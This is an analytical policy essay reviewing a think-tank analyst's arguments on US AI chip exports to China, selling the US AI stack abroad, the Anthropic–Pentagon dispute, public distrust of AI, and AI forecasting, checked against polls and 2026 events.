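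This doesn't prove that the earlier controls were harmless. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, another contributor to the CFR collection, argued that by imposing restrictions and then relaxing them, the United States had pushed China toward self-reliance and taught it that Washington would back down. If Liu is right, the controls may have done damage that Trump could not undo by lifting them.

### What China bought in 2026

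Reuters reported in May that the US government had approved sales of Nvidia H200 chips to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to speed up the approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But on July 14 he told Congress that exports had been "minimal" so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)).

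The delay was largely on the Chinese side. In January, customs officers reportedly told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country. By July, officials had told some companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, but should prefer Chinese chips for running them. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. Their US licenses covered up to 100,000 chips each, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China.

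| | H200s, or the equivalent |
|---|---|
| McGuire's scenario for one year of sales | 3 million |
| Most that China could buy under the January rule (CNAS) | About 890,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in early November (AsiaOne) | About 600,000 |
| Expected Chinese production in 2026 (CNAS) | About 390,000 |
| Most that Beijing was expected to approve, as of July (AsiaOne) | Under 200,000 |
| Received by each of several large internet companies (AsiaOne) | About 10,000 |

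On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to October 25 and was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The sales equaled about 2 percent of the roughly $108 billion in total revenue Nvidia had expected that quarter.

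At the Chinese street price a year earlier, roughly $35,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 H200s. Nvidia probably charged less, so the number may be higher. But the sales can't include most of the chips in Hong Kong, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each.

The flood of chips that deBlanc-Knowles warned about did not arrive, so we can't tell from 2026 whether it would have done the damage she expected. Her worry about supply looks better founded. If TSMC used production lines that could have made Blackwells to make the chips that sat unused in Hong Kong, US customers waited longer for theirs as a result.

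China also had other ways to add computing power. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered over three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow, with a total list price of more than $35 billion. If aggregate computing power is what matters, as deBlanc-Knowles argues, controls based mainly on each chip's performance will miss some of it.

### Selling the AI stack to everyone else

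In January 2026, deBlanc-Knowles predicted that the United States would make exporting its AI stack the "cornerstone" of its international AI strategy. She made the prediction in her entry in *Eight ways AI will shape geopolitics in 2026*, a collection by Brooking, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues (2026). She described the H200 decision as a sign that the administration believed the United States wins when other countries build AI with US technology. A month earlier she had argued that this particular sale would defeat that purpose, but in January she was predicting policy, not endorsing it.

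She expected more partnerships like those with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025, Trump had agreed to sell both countries advanced chips and to invest in huge Gulf data centers that would host US companies, while the Gulf states promised to invest tens of billions of dollars in AI in the United States. Saudi Arabia won final approval that November to import tens of thousands of chips, according to the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. Trump had cleared the way by dropping a Biden-era rule that restricted such exports. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* explained the main objection, that Chinese users might get hold of the chips or use them remotely.

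The forecast was right about the administration's aims. By January, the administration had a program to sell complete AI systems to allies and a separate initiative, Pax Silica, to secure supply chains among trusted partners. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, was still promising in November 2026 to promote "the global adoption of American technology".

But that promise came in the announcement of a rule that makes exporting harder. Companies now need a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that provide significant computing to Chinese-owned firms, wherever the data centers are. They also need one to sell the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sales to qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States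 are exempt if the exporter reports them.

Several of these countries are emerging markets of the kind where deBlanc-Knowles expected Washington to compete with China, but a Chinese company might also rent chips there that it can't import. The rule therefore fits the reasoning in her December essay but somewhat hinders the export drive she predicted in January. The administration seems to hope the exemption will serve both aims, since a US cloud company can still build a data center in Malaysia, while a Malaysian company has to wait for a license.

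DeBlanc-Knowles also warned that China might win these markets anyway. It led in open models, which anyone can download and run, and it focused on practical uses of AI. Governments and businesses with little money might prefer a free model and a ready-made application to a US system they have to pay for. It is hard to check whether they do, since downloading a free model leaves no sales record. Both countries could also succeed, because a data center full of Nvidia chips can run a Chinese model. The US would then have sold the hardware but lost the part of the stack that people use.

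### Research money and allies

She supports technology exports most clearly in a short comment on Trump's National Security Strategy, in a December 2025 collection by Kroenig, Marczak and colleagues. She agreed with the strategy that technological leadership is central to national security, and that technology can be a means of cooperation and influence, as China has shown. But she found no clear framework in it for exporting technology and building other countries' skills on the scale needed to counter China. She added that the administration's proposed $44 billion cut to federal research spending threatened to undermine its own goals.

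That last point fits her years at NSF, and it usefully adds to her argument about chips because export controls can slow a competitor but don't produce the next US advance. Her colleagues made the collection's other criticisms, including that Trump's tariffs had shaken allies' confidence. They also made those in the Council's July 2025 collection on the AI Action Plan, to which she did not contribute.

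She has written little about governing AI jointly with allies. None of the titles listed for her up to March 2026 is about common rules, standards or safety testing. In her essays, she mostly treats other countries as markets for the US to win before China does. The Atlantic Council lists a November 2025 collection on the US-Saudi deals among her publications, but credits it to the Council as a whole, so the listing isn't evidence of her views on the deals.

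Her case against chip sales depends on these countries more than she acknowledges. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, South Korea's SK Hynix supplies much of the memory that advanced AI chips need, and data centers in Southeast Asia can rent computing power to Chinese companies. The United States can't keep China short of compute without these governments' help, and she doesn't explain in her essay or her two shorter pieces what the United States should offer them in return.

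## Why does deBlanc-Knowles see public distrust as a threat to US AI policy?

DeBlanc-Knowles thinks that if the government and AI companies ignore Americans' distrust of AI, the issue will polarize politics and slow the technology. She argued this in March 2026, after the Pentagon blacklisted the AI company Anthropic for refusing to lift limits on military use of its models. Polls support her claim that Americans distrust AI. But the backlash since then has come from both parties, and it has not visibly reduced AI use or investment.

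### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. It was the first AI lab to deploy its models on classified networks, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not "in good conscience" agree to the demand, as O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*.

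The Pentagon's spokesman replied that the military had no interest in either use, and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway. But agencies can legally buy location data, browsing histories and financial records, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of someone's life. Anthropic asked for a clause against the bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information, and the Pentagon refused.

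On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the same day. In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The government had publicly used one of them, a 2018 law, only once before, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

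In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, and blocked Trump's government-wide ban. But on September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that overly restricted models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

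On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

### Her argument

DeBlanc-Knowles's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (Atlantic Council, 2026) argues that Americans distrust AI more than people in much of the rest of the world do. She says the administration took a position that most of the public opposes when it insisted on "all lawful uses" in the dispute. If officials and executives treat distrust as "noise to be managed", she warns, AI could quickly become a polarized issue, which would slow AI at home and make it harder for the United States to compete abroad.

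She had many examples of public discontent. People uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the usual rate after OpenAI announced its deal, and the company's hardware lead resigned. State legislators had introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026. Local opposition had blocked 20 data center projects, worth $98 billion, in one quarter of 2025.

### What the polls asked

Two of her three main figures come from a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that Eric Schmidt founded to continue NSCAI's work. Vigers and Lall reported the results in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. The third comes from a poll by NBC News (2026).

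| Her figure | Question | Respondents | Full result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% distrust AI | Do you trust AI to make fair and unbiased decisions? | US adults, 2025 | 2% trust it fully, 29% somewhat; 40% distrust it somewhat, 20% fully |
| 80% want safety rules | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or put speed first even if that means fewer rules? | Same survey | 80% rules, 9% speed, 11% unsure |
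| 57% see more risk than benefit | Do the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, or the risks outweigh the benefits? | 1,000 registered voters, February 27 to March 3, 2026 | 57% risks, 34% benefits, 9% both or unsure |

The first figure covers less than her essay suggests. Someone can doubt that AI makes fair decisions and still trust it to summarize a document. She had described the finding more accurately in an interview released in February.

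She also cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which 39 percent of Americans said AI products do more good than harm, compared with 75 to 80 percent of people in China, Indonesia and Thailand. The gap with parts of Asia is real, but the Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found more people concerned than excited across the 25 countries it covered, so concern about AI extends well beyond the US.

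The 80 percent figure shows a broad preference for caution, shared by 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans. But Gallup didn't ask which rules people wanted, and its question wasn't about military contracts. Polls from the weeks of the dispute are better evidence for her claim about "all lawful uses".

In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a survey of 1,976 adults, 53 percent said companies should be allowed to ban uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Only 29 percent would make companies give the military full access. The advocacy group Demand Progress (2026) polled 1,251 likely voters in early March. Two-thirds, including 52 percent of Republicans, said the government should not be able to force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for analyzing citizens' personal data.

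Opinion is less settled on the military's other uses of AI. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 adults in late March, 51 percent opposed using AI to select military targets and 36 percent supported it. On using it for military surveillance "for security purposes", 45 percent were in favor and 44 percent were opposed. In the 2025 Gallup survey, described in Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, 48 percent opposed developing autonomous weapons and 39 percent supported it, but support rose to 53 percent if other countries built them first. A government that believed China was building such weapons could therefore claim public backing. DeBlanc-Knowles's claim holds up well for surveillance of Americans but less well for weapons.

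She says NBC took its poll after the standoff, but interviewing began on the day of the Pentagon's deadline. The question didn't mention Anthropic or the military, and NBC published no earlier result for comparison, so the 57 percent can't show whether the dispute changed anyone's mind. Opinion of AI was certainly getting worse. Quinnipiac found that 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent in April 2025. But that year also brought layoffs, higher electricity bills and reports of chatbots harming teenagers.

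### Has distrust polarized politics?

None of the polls she cites tests her prediction about polarization, and most other evidence from before the midterms points to agreement between the parties. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was "not a polarized issue". When NBC asked which party would handle AI better, 20 percent chose the Republicans and 19 percent the Democrats, and 33 percent said neither was good.

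Polls show some signs of a partisan divide. In Quinnipiac's poll, 49 percent of Democrats were "very concerned" about AI, compared with 28 percent of Republicans. The Anthropic dispute was more partisan than AI in general. Among people who had heard of it, 57 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans told ITIF's pollsters that penalizing the company was government overreach.

Most of her examples involve objections from both parties. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the administration's attempt to stop states from regulating AI. Democratic lawmakers in New York and Maine and Republicans in Oklahoma wanted temporary bans on new data centers.

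On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and nearly all went against the industry, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

These votes support her warning that public opposition can obstruct the AI build-out, but polarization played little part in them, and it is unclear how much distrust of AI did. In March, 65 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac they would oppose a data center in their community, and 72 percent of them cited electricity costs. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day may still not want to pay for the electricity it uses. Companies could address that complaint by covering the cost themselves, without changing anything about surveillance or weapons.

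AI mattered less in the midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. But AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. Transformer also judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Depending on its provisions, such a law could be the slowdown deBlanc-Knowles fears or part of the remedy she wants.

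### Use and investment are still growing

The main objection to her argument is that Americans keep using AI they don't trust, and companies keep paying for more of it. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on a survey of 3,152 adults in June, found that use had risen significantly in a year while trust was low and largely unchanged. In the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 percent used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*.

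Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026. They spent about $410 billion in 2025.

In the 2025 Gallup survey, 46 percent of people who use AI trusted it, compared with 31 percent of all adults. Trust may lead some people to use AI, but most don't seem to need to trust it first, since use has grown so much while trust has stayed flat.

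In her defense, companies plan data centers years ahead, and the November votes were only a month ago. Distrust may affect the industry slowly, through building permits and new laws, even if people keep using chatbots.

The last step in her argument, that a slowdown would weaken the United States abroad, is the least developed. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests a more direct danger, arguing that the country's bid for technological leadership depends on trust that its companies are free from government influence. A foreign buyer who sees Washington punish a company for setting limits may hesitate to rely on any US supplier, which would hurt the technology exports that deBlanc-Knowles supports.

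### What would a new social contract contain?

DeBlanc-Knowles called for "a concerted effort to rebuild the social contract" on AI but didn't say what companies or the government should do. She mentioned two steps the administration had already taken. Seven large AI companies had signed a pledge to cover the cost of the extra energy their data centers need, and a new policy framework proposed protections for children, action against AI scams and limits on copying people's voices or faces. She saw these as signs that the administration was beginning to notice public resistance, though the Anthropic dispute had since intensified it. She does not seem to have published a more detailed proposal since. The privacy strategy she co-wrote in 2023 was far more specific about how to earn trust.

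Independent safety testing is one possible term. In the Gallup survey she cites, 72 percent of Americans said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, 48 percent said the government should and 37 percent said the companies themselves should. Independent testing might also suit a public that doubts its regulators. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 67 percent distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59 percent distrusted companies, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

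### Accidents, investment and forecasting

She had already described distrust as a risk in video interviews for the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), released in February. She imagined a series of accidents that people blamed on AI. Because so many Americans already distrust AI, consumers would lose confidence, businesses would see more risk in adopting it, and investment would slow as a result. This route is more plausible than polarization because it needs no change in party politics. It had not happened by late 2026, when spending was still rising steeply.

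DeBlanc-Knowles is hopeful about the next decade partly because of "world models", which predict the next action in the world rather than the next word, as language models do. She thinks they could bring AI out of the computer and into robots, and that only then would AI have its full effect on society.

She was more doubtful about AI forecasting and said she would not trust current systems to predict global affairs reliably. In her view, AI works well where patterns are stable and past data is plentiful, as with near-term weather, traffic or aircraft maintenance, but politics depends on human decisions. She compared predicting politics to predicting the Super Bowl, where an AI system could pick out the likely contenders but not foresee the tackle that ends a star player's season.

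No human could foresee that tackle either, so it is fairer to compare AI's forecasts with people's. The Forecasting Research Institute runs an ongoing contest that does this. It scores each forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an 80 percent chance to an event that happens scores 0.04. In October 2025, the institute reported an average of 0.081 for "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record, and 0.101 for the best AI model, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. The best models had already overtaken the general public, and if the trend at that time continued, they would match the superforecasters around the end of 2026.

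By that measure, her caution was reasonable when she spoke, but it may not remain reasonable for long. The contest is easier for AI than diplomacy would be, because many of its questions involve forecasting data series such as prices and economic statistics, which have the kind of history she said AI needs.

She also said that AI cannot "creatively think of a new event". The contest doesn't test this, because it gives the models their questions. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, since any chatbot can describe a coup or a treaty that has never happened. It is harder to pick, from thousands of invented events, the few that a government should prepare for.
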